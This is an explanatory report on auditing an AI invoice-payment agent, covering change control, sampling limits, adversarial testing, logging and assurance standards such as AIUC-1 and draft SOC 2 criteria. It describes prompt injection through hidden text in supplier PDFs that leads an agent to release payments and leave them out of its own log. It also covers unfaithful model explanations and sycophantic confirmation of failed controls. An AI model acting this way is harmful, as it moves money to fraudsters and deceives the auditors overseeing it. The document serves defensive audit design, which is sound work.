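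Supplier updates are another obstacle to benchmarking. The PCAOB considers purchased software especially suitable for benchmarking if the supplier doesn't let customers alter the code, because the code is then unlikely to change. Customers can't alter a rented model either, but the supplier can replace it overnight, and the auditor has no compilation date to inspect. Many suppliers offer dated versions that stay fixed, which helps until they retire the version the company uses.

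In this respect, the agent is more like a clerk than a program. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, since renumbered AS 2110, has auditors test whether a company applies its manual controls consistently. Auditors usually do this by examining a sample, commonly 25 to 60 items for a control that operates many times a day.

Part of the payment process can still qualify for benchmarking. If a fixed program checks the delivery record and enforces the daily cap, the auditor can test that program with a few payments and then rely on it as long as change controls remain effective. The auditor needs to repeat tests only on how the agent reads PDFs and handles differences. Keeping the final payment decision outside the model therefore makes the audit cheaper and the payments safer.

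### What counts as a change

A change to ordinary software usually means new code or a new setting. A change to an agent can also involve its model, its standing instructions or its retrieval data (the material it looks up while it works, such as supplier contracts). COSO lets the company decide how much to retest. The manufacturer could use a scheme like this one.

| What changes | Example | Who approves | Retesting |
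|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier offers a newer model | Osei and the head of IT | All test cases several times, then a new sample of live invoices |
| Standing instructions | "Ignore freight differences under $50" | Osei and a colleague who did not write the sentence | All test cases several times |
| Retrieval data | The agent starts using a second folder of contracts | The owner of the contracts and Osei | Cases that depend on contract terms |
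| Tools | The agent can now issue credit notes | Osei and the person who maintains the segregation-of-duties matrix | All test cases, plus attacks that try to misuse the new tool |
| Thresholds | The payment limit rises from $10,000 to $15,000 | Two people, one from outside accounts payable | Cases just below and above the new limit, then a sample of payments between the old and new limits |

A change to the instructions requires running all the test cases because one sentence can affect cases it doesn't mention. If Osei tells the agent to "pay urgent invoices first", the agent may start paying urgent invoices that have no delivery record. Testing only urgent invoices with complete records would not reveal this.

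Retrieval data needs a lighter process, because staff may add contracts every day and nobody would approve each one as if it were new software. The company can restrict who may add a contract and retest the agent when it adds a new source. An ordinary program that calculates interest also depends on a table of rates, and its auditor has to consider who can edit the table.

Updates by the supplier are the hardest to control. The manufacturer can ask for advance notice in the contract, use a fixed version and test the next one before switching. It also needs a way to detect unannounced updates. In another of COSO's examples, a legal team returned to an earlier version within 24 hours of learning that a supplier's update had made its document reader less accurate. But the team only monitored accuracy quarterly, so the worse version could have run for almost three months. In that time, about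 60 working days, the manufacturer would process 9,600 invoices.

To find unapproved changes, the auditor needs a record that doesn't depend on anybody filing a ticket. The payment program could store a fingerprint of the agent's configuration with every payment, a short code calculated from the instructions, tools, thresholds and model version that changes if any of them does. If the year's payments carry nine different fingerprints and the company has approvals for only eight of them, somebody changed the agent without approval, and the auditor can count the payments affected. The fingerprint wouldn't change if a supplier replaced the model but kept its version name, which only repeated tests are likely to catch.

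### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor picks 60 of the year's 40,000 invoices at random, checks each against the order and the delivery record, and finds no mistakes. The agent's true error rate could be zero, or it could be a few percent and the sample missed the mistakes by chance.

If the agent gets a share *p* of invoices wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen invoices are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor can look for the error rate at which a clean sample would occur only one time in ten. At any higher rate, a clean sample would be rarer still. Solving for *p* gives the 90% upper limit:

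*upper limit = 1 − 0.1^(1/n)*

The table applies this to clean samples of different sizes, at five minutes per invoice.

| Invoices checked, all correct | 90% upper limit on the error rate | Errors this would allow among 40,000 invoices | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | about 3,500 | 2 |
| 60 | 3.8% | about 1,500 | 5 |
| 230 | 1.0% | about 400 | 19 |
| 2,300 | 0.1% | about 40 | 192 |

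A sample of 60 can be enough for a SOX audit, even though it leaves room for 1,500 errors, if the auditor chooses the invoices sensibly. Only 5% of the manufacturer's invoices are for more than $10,000, but they make up $200 million of the $210 million total. A random sample of 60 would include about three of them. If the auditor draws all 60 from these 2,000 large invoices and finds no errors, the upper limit of 3.8% corresponds to about 75 invoices. At the average of $100,000 each, they would total $7.5 million, which is below the $10 million threshold. A sample of 25 with no errors would leave up to $17.6 million in doubt.

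One mistake in the 60 would raise the upper limit to about 6.3%, or $12.7 million of large invoices. The auditor would then have to check more invoices or find another control to catch the errors. These amounts are rough because they assume that each wrong invoice is of average size and wrong for its full amount.

The calculation also assumes that the agent stayed the same all year. If the supplier updated the model on 1 October, the old model would have processed about 45 of 60 invoices sampled evenly over the year, and the new one 15. Fifteen clean invoices give an upper limit of 14%. The SOX opinion covers the controls at the end of December, so the auditor should take most of the sample from the last quarter.

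Errors may also cluster in one kind of document. The legal team in COSO's example found its document reader accurate in tests on clean PDFs, but it did much worse on scanned faxes. If a supplier sends the manufacturer 40 faxed invoices a year, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 94% of the time. An auditor who knows how the agent works will deliberately include some faxes.

### Why normal invoices are no evidence about attacks

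A random sample estimates how well the agent handles the invoices it usually receives, not the ones an attacker would choose because the agent handles them badly. If nobody attacked the manufacturer this year, the sample would be equally clean whether the agent obeys every hidden instruction or ignores them all.

A larger sample would still probably miss a single attack. If one of the 40,000 invoices contains a prompt injection, a sample of 60 has a 0.15% chance of including it, and a sample of 2,300 has about a 6% chance. Even an auditor who read every invoice would learn only about attacks that someone had already tried, and an attacker who finds one that works can send it again the next day.

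### Other ways to test the agent

The manufacturer and its auditor can choose among four other kinds of test. The costs in the table are rough guesses for a company of this size.

| Test | What it can show | What it can miss | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed program rechecks every payment | Whether each payment had a matching order and delivery on record | False records, and poor judgement in settling differences | A few weeks to build, then very little; about 3,300 hours a year if people did it |
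| Replaying fixed test cases after each change | Whether the change broke something that used to work | Kinds of invoice that are not among the cases | 100 hours to prepare 300 cases, then a few dollars per run |
| Adversarial testing | That a particular attack works | Attacks the testers did not think of | $20,000 for ten days of a specialist's time |
| Continuous monitoring | That the agent has started to behave differently | Mistakes the agent has made at the same rate since the start | An hour a day to investigate alerts |

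Rechecking every payment eliminates sampling uncertainty, but only for questions that a fixed program can answer. Thomson Reuters' *AICPA Issues Technical Q&As on Technology Use in Financial Statement Audits* quotes the AICPA's view that analysing a complete population may not eliminate the need for sampling. For the invoice agent, the auditor would still want to sample the differences the agent marked as resolved. If the recheck flags 2% of payments, somebody also has to investigate those 800 payments. If the company runs the recheck before each payment, it can block payments that fail, which makes the recheck a preventive control.

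Replaying the same cases is the best test of a change because everything else stays the same. The 300 cases should include faxes, credit notes, partial deliveries and invoices just above the limit, with the correct result for each. Running each case several times shows how much the agent's answers vary. The company should withhold some cases from the agent's developers, who could otherwise adjust the instructions to suit only those 300.

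The company also has to decide what counts as passing. COSO suggests that for generative AI, acceptable ranges on several measures may replace a single pass or fail. The manufacturer might accept a wrong expense category in 2% of cases but allow no payments without a delivery. It should set these limits before the test, because afterward there will be pressure to accept whatever the agent achieved.

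In adversarial testing, specialists try to make the agent release a payment it shouldn't, for example by hiding instructions in a PDF. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but failed attacks are weaker evidence that the agent is safe. If 60 attacks fail, the 3.8% limit does not apply to the next real attack, because the testers' attempts are not a random sample of what a criminal might try. The test is still worth its cost for an agent that can move money, especially after the company adds a tool. Certification schemes for agents have begun to require such tests on a schedule.

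Monitoring tracks the agent's behaviour over time, such as the share of differences it resolves without help. If that share jumps from 60% to 85% in a week, the supplier may have changed the model, or an attacker may have found a phrase that manipulates it. Monitoring can catch problems that nobody thought to test for, but usually only after some payments have gone out. The monitor needs tests too, because a lack of alerts may mean that it is broken.

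The fixed recheck should come first, because it covers every payment and can stop a bad one. Replaying cases takes few enough resources to do daily, and doing so would also reveal an unannounced model update. Klokner (2026), in *AI in the Audit Room*, reports that most organisations have a policy for AI but far fewer test whether it works, and that internal auditors often find errors only after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public.

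### When a log is good evidence

If a sampled payment looks wrong, the auditor has to reconstruct what happened. For the $9,640 that the agent paid at 2:14 a.m., the auditor could trace the payment from the bank statement to the ERP system, then to the agent run that released it, and finally to the email with the invoice. This is easy if every system records the same transaction number. Otherwise, the auditor has to match entries by time and amount, which is unreliable when the agent releases dozens of payments within a few minutes.

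How useful the agent's log is depends partly on who writes it. The orchestration software should record every action automatically, in storage that neither the agent's account nor its developers can edit. If the agent writes its own entries, a hidden instruction that makes it release a payment can also make it leave that payment out of the log. COSO lists the prompts, outputs, model version and settings among the records to keep. A full log will contain suppliers' bank details, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

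A log can be accurate but incomplete. To check that it is complete, the auditor should start from a record outside the log. If the bank shows 38,000 payments by the agent and the log has entries for 37,940, the 60 missing ones deserve more attention than any sample from the log. The bank has no record of payments that the agent attempted and another program blocked, so the log entries should also have consecutive numbers. A gap would suggest that somebody deleted an entry.

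The auditor should also see the original invoice file as it arrived, because a log with only the amounts the agent extracted would not include hidden white text, and a clerk looking at the page would not see it either. The PCAOB has amended its standards to specify how auditors should evaluate outside information that a company gives them in electronic form (Federal Register, 2024). A supplier's PDF is this kind of information. The amendments, which also emphasise controls over IT, apply to financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025, so 2026 is the first year they cover for the manufacturer.

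### The agent's explanation

The log may include the agent's reason for a payment, such as "warehouse confirmed delivery by phone". The auditor can check this claim by asking the warehouse and looking for the goods in the stock records. With the $9,800 invoice for machine parts, the agent would have copied that reason from the fraudster's PDF.

An explanation can also be wrong about what led to the action. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always A. The models then often chose A when it was wrong, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. Those models are old, but a plausible explanation from a newer model is still not proof of why it acted. The auditor can learn more by replaying the invoice without the phone call that confirmed the delivery. If the agent still pays, the call was not why it paid.

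### Agents that perform controls

When an agent takes over part of a control from an employee, the control becomes more automated but not necessarily easier to audit. Compact's *Benchmarking IT Application Controls* gives the example of an accounts payable clerk who checks a program's list of proposed payments for errors. The auditor can test once whether the program produces a reliable list, but must also sample the clerk's follow-up. If an agent does the follow-up, the auditor still needs the sample, because the agent's judgement can vary from one list to the next.

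The sample should also come from the agent's actual work. Watching the agent review one list correctly, like watching the clerk do it, helps the auditor understand the control but is weak evidence about the other 249 working days.

### Agents that test controls

*AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 90% of internal audit departments use AI and 77% include assessments of AI in their audit plans. At least 13% therefore use AI without planning to assess it.

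Agents could make internal audits much more thorough. An agent could check the list of departing employees against every open account, or read all 2,000 large invoices instead of a sample of 60. It could do this every week, so the company would not have to wait for the annual audit to learn of a problem.

Whether the outside auditor can use the results is less clear. The PCAOB lets auditors use the work of a company's internal auditors, its other staff and third parties, after assessing how competent and objective they are. Auditors should not use the work of people whose competence or objectivity is low, and the riskier a control is, the more of the testing they must do themselves. The standard defines objectivity as the ability to work impartially and with "intellectual honesty", which is hard to assess in software. The auditor would probably assess the people who set up the testing agent,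 then repeat some of its tests.

The auditor should also ask whether the testing agent and the invoice agent share a model, a developer or instructions. Suppose the invoice agent gets 1% of its 40,000 invoices wrong and the testing agent normally misses a fifth of errors. If their mistakes are independent, the testing agent will miss about 80 of the 400 errors. If both agents misread the same documents in the same way, it could miss all 400. COSO suggests comparing the outputs of independent models or using a fixed program as the benchmark. A fixed program is better where it can do the job, because it is less likely to make the same mistakes as a model.

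### What auditors' own bodies advise

The AICPA published a practice aid, *AI Considerations for Financial Statement Auditors*, in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial statement auditors*). One section covers companies that use AI in their financial reporting, and the other covers auditors who use it in their own work.

The practice aid's main advice for an auditor of the invoice agent is to find out early how far the company relies on AI, distinguish AI from ordinary automation when assessing risk, and make sure the audit team has enough technical knowledge. Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that the AICPA still plans to add more detailed guidance on assessing the risk of material misstatement and evaluating evidence when a company uses AI. An auditor would most want help with those subjects when deciding how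 many of the agent's invoices to check.

The aid is firmer on auditors' own tools. It says the partner in charge of an audit should understand the AI tools the team uses, confirm that the firm has approved them, and make sure staff use them correctly. Jennifer Burns, the AICPA's chief auditor, said that "the auditor remains responsible for the audit and the audit opinion". A firm therefore can't blame an agent's supplier if the agent overlooks an error.

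The California accountancy society CalCPA advises auditors to check whether a tool calculates exact results or makes predictions, and to test whether the company data they feed into it is accurate and complete. If the manufacturer's list of payments leaves out one bank account, an agent that examines the whole list will still miss every payment from that account.

Auditors also need to question AI tools carefully. In a poll at an AICPA conference, they reported using AI most for accounting and audit research. AICPA & CIMA's *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) warns that they can rely on AI too much and that it is prone to sycophancy, or agreeing with the user. If an auditor asks an agent to confirm that a control worked, it may do so even if the control failed. It is safer to ask for a list of every case where the control failed, with the record for each, because the auditor can check the list.

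The PCAOB, whose standards apply to the manufacturer because it is a public company, has been slower to advise on AI. In a May 2024 report, its technology working group urged it to issue guidance and try out AI in the field, but the board did not release the report until September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Task Force Calls on Audit Regulator to Champion AI Adoption* (2025). Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects* reports that the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board, which writes the rules for audits of private companies, is considering whether auditors need guidance on agents.

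KPMG's *AI and automation in financial reporting* (2024) focuses on how companies should identify the risks of these tools and develop policies and procedures to address them. This is a sensible start, but a policy does not measure how often an agent misses an error.

An audit firm can measure a testing agent's miss rate before relying on it. The firm could plant 60 known errors, such as a changed amount or a missing delivery, among real invoices and count how many the agent finds. If the agent finds all 60, the same formula puts its miss rate below 3.8% with 90% confidence, but only for errors like those planted.

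## AIUC-1 and the draft 2027 SOC 2 criteria

The manufacturer and its auditor had to design most of their tests for the invoice agent themselves. Two organisations are now working on requirements that many companies could share. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed new SOC 2 criteria that include points of focus on AI.

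### The requirements of AIUC-1

The July 2026 version of AIUC-1 has 51 requirements in six domains. AIUC reproduces it in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities.

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
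| Security | 10 | Stop agents from acting beyond their authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before deployment |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

Under each requirement, AIUC lists controls that a company "should" have and often others that it "may" add. The requirements that apply depend on what the agent can do and where it works, and some are optional. According to the compliance company Aguardic, in an earlier version with 49 requirements, all seven on data and privacy were mandatory, while some on security were mandatory and some optional.

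The optional requirements in the July version include flagging high-risk output for human review and giving users a way to pause or stop the agent. Making the second one optional is odd, because AIUC advised the FSB that staff should be able to pause an agent or revoke its access, and that somebody should test whether this works. A customer should therefore ask which optional requirements a certified supplier chose.

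Requirement A003 requires a company to restrict what data an agent can reach "based on task, user role, agent role and context". The invoice agent's task is to match invoices, so it needs to read invoices, purchase orders, delivery records and payment terms, but not payroll. Limits based on context could be narrower. While the agent handles an invoice for steel brackets, it may need only the bracket supplier's contract. If it cannot reach other suppliers' contracts, a hidden instruction in the invoice could not make it copy their prices into an email. Limits based on user role would prevent a junior buyer from using the agent to read files that the buyer cannot open.

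Some of the most useful measures for the invoice agent are optional under A003, including a unique identity for each agent, permissions limited to a single subtask, and segregation of duties across systems. The manufacturer could therefore probably meet A003 with the two agents that together sent $8,700 to a fraudster, since each read only the data it needed.

Requirement D003 covers the payments themselves. Under it, a company should restrict the agent to approved tools, check the details of each action before it takes effect, and enforce "rate limits and transaction caps". The manufacturer's $50,000 daily cap is one such control. But AIUC does not set a maximum for the cap, so a company with a cap of $5 million a day might also comply. Human approval of sensitive actions is again optional.

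AIUC has since added a requirement, A008, on passwords, keys and tokens. One suggested control is to keep OAuth tokens in a dedicated, encrypted store and fetch each one only when the agent needs it. An auditor applying A008 at Context.ai would have had to ask how the company stored its users' tokens, whereas under SOC 2 the auditor decides whether to ask. A008 does not specifically cover how quickly a company can revoke all its tokens after a break-in, which also mattered at Context.ai.

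### Outside tests every three months

AIUC-1 includes six kinds of outside test, each carried out at least every three months. They cover harmful output, output outside the agent's purpose, other risks specific to the agent, invented facts, unauthorised use of tools, and resistance to attacks such as prompt injection.

The tool test matters most for the invoice agent. A tester might send an invoice for goods that never arrived, ask the agent to pay a supplier that nobody approved, or split a $30,000 invoice into four of $7,500 to stay under the $10,000 limit. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms and received a certificate in May, says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents.

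Accredited outside auditors check the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring technical tests. AIUC then reviews the results and issues the certificate, which the company must renew every year. Schellman, an American CPA firm, was the first accredited auditor. BSI, the British standards body, audits governance, policies, processes and operational controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

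The company that wrote the standard, AIUC, therefore also runs the attacks on the agent, which are the most informative part of the examination. Under AIUC-1, companies should use qualified third parties for most of these tests and keep records of the third parties' independence. AIUC is a third party to the company it tests, but it also sells the certificate that depends on the result.

An AIUC-1 certificate covers only particular agents. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, companies usually begin with their riskiest agents. A supplier might hold a certificate for its customer service agent but also sell an invoice agent that nobody has tested. Customers therefore have to check that the certificate covers the product they are buying, much as they check the system boundary in a SOC 2 report.

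If the manufacturer bought a certified agent and then raised the daily cap to $500,000, the supplier's certificate would not cover that change. AIUC told the FSB that a provider's certificate does not by itself show that a customer has configured an agent properly. It also suggested that financial institutions record the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can initiate, and how long it takes to detect and reverse a mistake. The treasurer would learn more about the invoice agent from those figures than from the certificate.

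### Who pays when a certified agent fails

Companies can combine an AIUC-1 certificate with insurance for AI agents, according to Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026). Supporters argue that the insurance gives AIUC a reason to be strict, since a lax certificate would lead to claims. PowerToFly's *AIUC-1 explained* says that insurance through Lloyd's of London gives the auditor "real skin in the game".

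AIUC has less at stake than an insurer would, because its partner insurer pays the claims. Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC earns commission on the partner's policies, plus a contingent commission, which is normally an extra payment for a group of policies with few claims. The accredited auditors who check the controls have even less at stake, because they earn their fee whether or not there are claims.

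Suppose a policy costs $50,000 a year, and AIUC earns an ordinary commission of 15% and up to a further 5% if claims are low. On 200 such policies, AIUC would earn $1.5 million in ordinary commission and up to $500,000 extra. A few large losses could cost it the extra $500,000, which gives it a reason to test carefully. But selling more policies would increase both amounts, and a company that fails the tests is less likely to buy one, so AIUC also has a reason to be lenient. The rates are invented, but any arrangement of this kind creates both incentives.

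The partner insurer has a stronger interest in strict tests. If certified agents cause too many losses, the insurer can raise its prices or stop covering them, which would hurt AIUC's business. But serious losses are rare and the standard is new, so the insurer may need several years of claims to notice a problem.

Those insurance claims could eventually make AIUC-1 more valuable. Marsh had to compare claims with companies' own answers about their controls, but an insurer of certified agents could compare claims with test results. It could then learn, for example, whether agents with payment caps cause smaller losses than agents without them. No such comparison appears to have been possible so far.

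AIUC disclosed its commercial interest to the FSB and warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". AIUC's own tests carry this risk. If their attack scenarios leave out a technique that works, every certified agent could be vulnerable to it, and the insurer could face many claims at once.

### The joint product with the AICPA

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a partnership. Their joint product combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). They call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The product is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

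Combining AIUC-1 testing with a SOC 2 audit makes sense because each can find problems that the other would probably miss. Suppose a developer leaves the supplier and IT forgets to close an account that can edit the agent's instructions. AIUC's attacks would not reveal the open account, because the agent still behaves normally, but a SOC 2 auditor might find it. Conversely, a line of hidden text could make the agent release a payment even if the supplier's accounts and approvals were all in order, and only an attack on the agent would expose that weakness.

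The Journal of Accountancy calls the joint product an "assurance certification", although Amy Pawlicki of the AICPA stressed that a SOC 2 examination is not a certification. Many buyers already treat a SOC 2 report as a pass and never read the test results. A certificate may encourage this unless customers also receive a list of the attacks that succeeded and what the supplier did about them.

Finance software companies have already started to buy AIUC-1 certificates on their own. BlackLine, whose software helps companies reconcile accounts and close their books, said on 18 November that it was the first agentic financial operations platform to earn one (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). KPMG's US firm was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have a certified AI capability.

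A public company that uses a certified agent in its accounts still needs other evidence for its SOX audit. An agent could resist every attack in AIUC's tests and still record an expense in the wrong month. The company's auditor would need to test separately whether the agent records expenses in the right period, or find a SOC 1 report that covers this.

### What the AICPA proposes to change

The AICPA's draft would replace the 2017 criteria that auditors now use. Umesh (2026), in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, reports that the draft would combine overlapping concepts, remove criteria no longer needed and add requirements in areas that need more attention. The AI topics are in the new points of focus. The table pairs each topic with a check it might prompt at a company that sells an invoice agent. The checks are illustrations, not part of the draft.

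| New point of focus | A possible check |
|---|---|
| AI governance | A named person is responsible for the agent and can stop it |
| Model monitoring | Staff investigate if the agent suddenly settles far more differences without help |
| Prompt manipulation | Hidden text in an invoice does not lead to a payment |
| Data poisoning | An outsider cannot add a false contract to the folder the agent consults |
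| Disclosure of AI-generated output | People who receive the agent's emails can tell that software wrote them |
| Management of training data | The company does not train a model on a customer's invoices without permission |
| Risks from automated decisions | A person decides what to do when a delivery record is missing |

Like the existing points of focus, the new ones would not bind suppliers. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the supplier and auditor decide whether the controls materially meet the criteria. A supplier might argue that prompt manipulation is irrelevant because only paying customers can send documents to its agent. A good auditor would challenge this, because the invoices those customers send come from other companies.

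The new points of focus could still improve examinations. An auditor who knows little about agents would at least have to consider prompt manipulation, and some auditors already treat points of focus almost as requirements. But if compliance platforms turn each point into another policy template, suppliers will produce more documents without necessarily making their agents safer.

Umesh's summary mentions no new criterion for non-human identities, such as service accounts and AI agents. If the final criteria do not add one, auditors would examine an agent's access under the general criteria, whose points of focus already cover system and service accounts. A requirement to keep a complete list of agents, each with a human owner, would be a modest addition and would give auditors a population to test, which they often lack now.

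In November the AICPA proposed a separate update to the description criteria, which set out how a supplier describes its system in a SOC 2 report (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The update could matter as much to customers as the new points of focus. If every description had to list the agents in a product and what each can do, a customer would see immediately when a new assistant was missing from the report.

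The AICPA is accepting comments on the new criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they would apply to engagements "starting on or after 31 December 2027", according to Umesh, and suppliers could adopt them earlier. A supplier that waits until that date and then orders a report covering all of 2028 would probably deliver it in early 2029, more than two years after the draft appeared. Customers who don't want to wait can ask for early adoption when they negotiate a contract.

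### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST overlays

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers the management system an organisation uses for AI, including its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that, unlike AIUC-1, the standard does not examine how an agent behaves. At the manufacturer, an ISO auditor would check whether somebody had assessed the risk of false payments, chosen measures against it and reviewed whether they worked, but would not normally send the agent a forged invoice to test it.

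This approach suits a company with 80 AI tools, which are too many to test with simulated attacks every quarter. It also has more independent oversight than AIUC-1. In the United States, the accreditation body ANAB checks the firms that issue ISO 42001 certificates, and it accredited the first one in September 2024, according to the accounting firm Sensiba. AIUC, by contrast, accredits the auditors for its own standard.

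NIST is adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI. In August 2025 it published a concept paper proposing "control overlays" for several kinds of system, including single agents and groups of agents. An overlay selects the relevant controls from the catalogue and explains how to apply them. For example, an overlay could explain how to apply least privilege, which is already in the catalogue, to each tool an agent can use.

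NIST does not certify companies against its overlays, so they affect a supplier only if a government agency, customer or auditor chooses to use them. They could be very useful to SOC 2 auditors, who have few neutral references for AI agents when judging whether the controls a supplier wrote for itself are good enough.

| | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST overlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | AIUC | The AICPA writes the criteria, and the supplier writes the controls | ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies | NIST |
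| Who tests | Accredited auditors and AIUC | A CPA firm | A certification body, usually an accredited one | Nobody, unless a customer or agency arranges it |
| What they test | Controls over particular agents, and the agents' behaviour | Controls over a system that the supplier defines | The management system for AI | The selected security controls |
| How often | Technical tests every three months and an audit every year | Usually every year | Usually every year, with a full audit every three years | No fixed schedule |
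| What follows a failure | The company fixes the problem, or AIUC can refuse the certificate | The auditor reports exceptions and may qualify the opinion | The company corrects the problem or can lose the certificate | The customer or agency decides |

### Keeping up with new models

A yearly report can become outdated quickly when suppliers change their models often. Suppose the invoice agent's model changes at a random time between two outside tests. At 160 invoices a day, the new model would process an average of about 20,000 invoices before the next test if tests are yearly, and about 5,000 if they are quarterly. Quarterly tests are better, but 5,000 invoices is still too many to pay using an unchecked model.

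To fill this gap, AIUC-1 relies on the company to decide which changes need formal approval and to test the system before making them. AIUC's examples of such changes include choosing a new model, materially editing the standing instructions, and a 10% change in the agent's test performance. The 10% threshold is much too loose for an invoice agent. If its accuracy fell from 99.5% to 95%, its errors would rise from 200 to 2,000 a year without reaching the threshold.

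AIUC gave the FSB better advice on this point, which was to reassess the affected controls whenever an agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions or approval thresholds change materially. An outside tester could apply this between quarterly visits by keeping a set of secret test cases and running them automatically after each change, at little cost.

Yearly SOC 2 reports have one advantage over a quarterly test, which shows how the agent behaved on a particular date. In a Type 2 examination, the auditor can sample the changes made during the year and check whether the supplier tested and approved each one before release. If it did, a customer has some reason to trust the next change, even though the report does not cover it.

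Detailed requirements can also become outdated. AIUC updates its standard every quarter, and in early 2026 it merged two requirements into others. In the July 2026 version, it still suggests using the 2023 edition of NIST's classification of attacks, although NIST published a new edition in March 2025 and AIUC cites that one in its response to the FSB. Frequent updates also make certificates harder to compare, because two companies certified six months apart may have met different requirements. AIUC sensibly recommends recording which version of the criteria an assessor used.

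The AICPA's general criteria avoid this problem, but they let suppliers choose very different controls. A mixture would probably work better. Attack scenarios need frequent updates because criminals invent new tricks, but limits on what an agent can do should last much longer. A rule that blocks payment without a delivery record protects the manufacturer whether the agent misread a fax, followed instructions in hidden text or was compromised by an attack nobody had foreseen.
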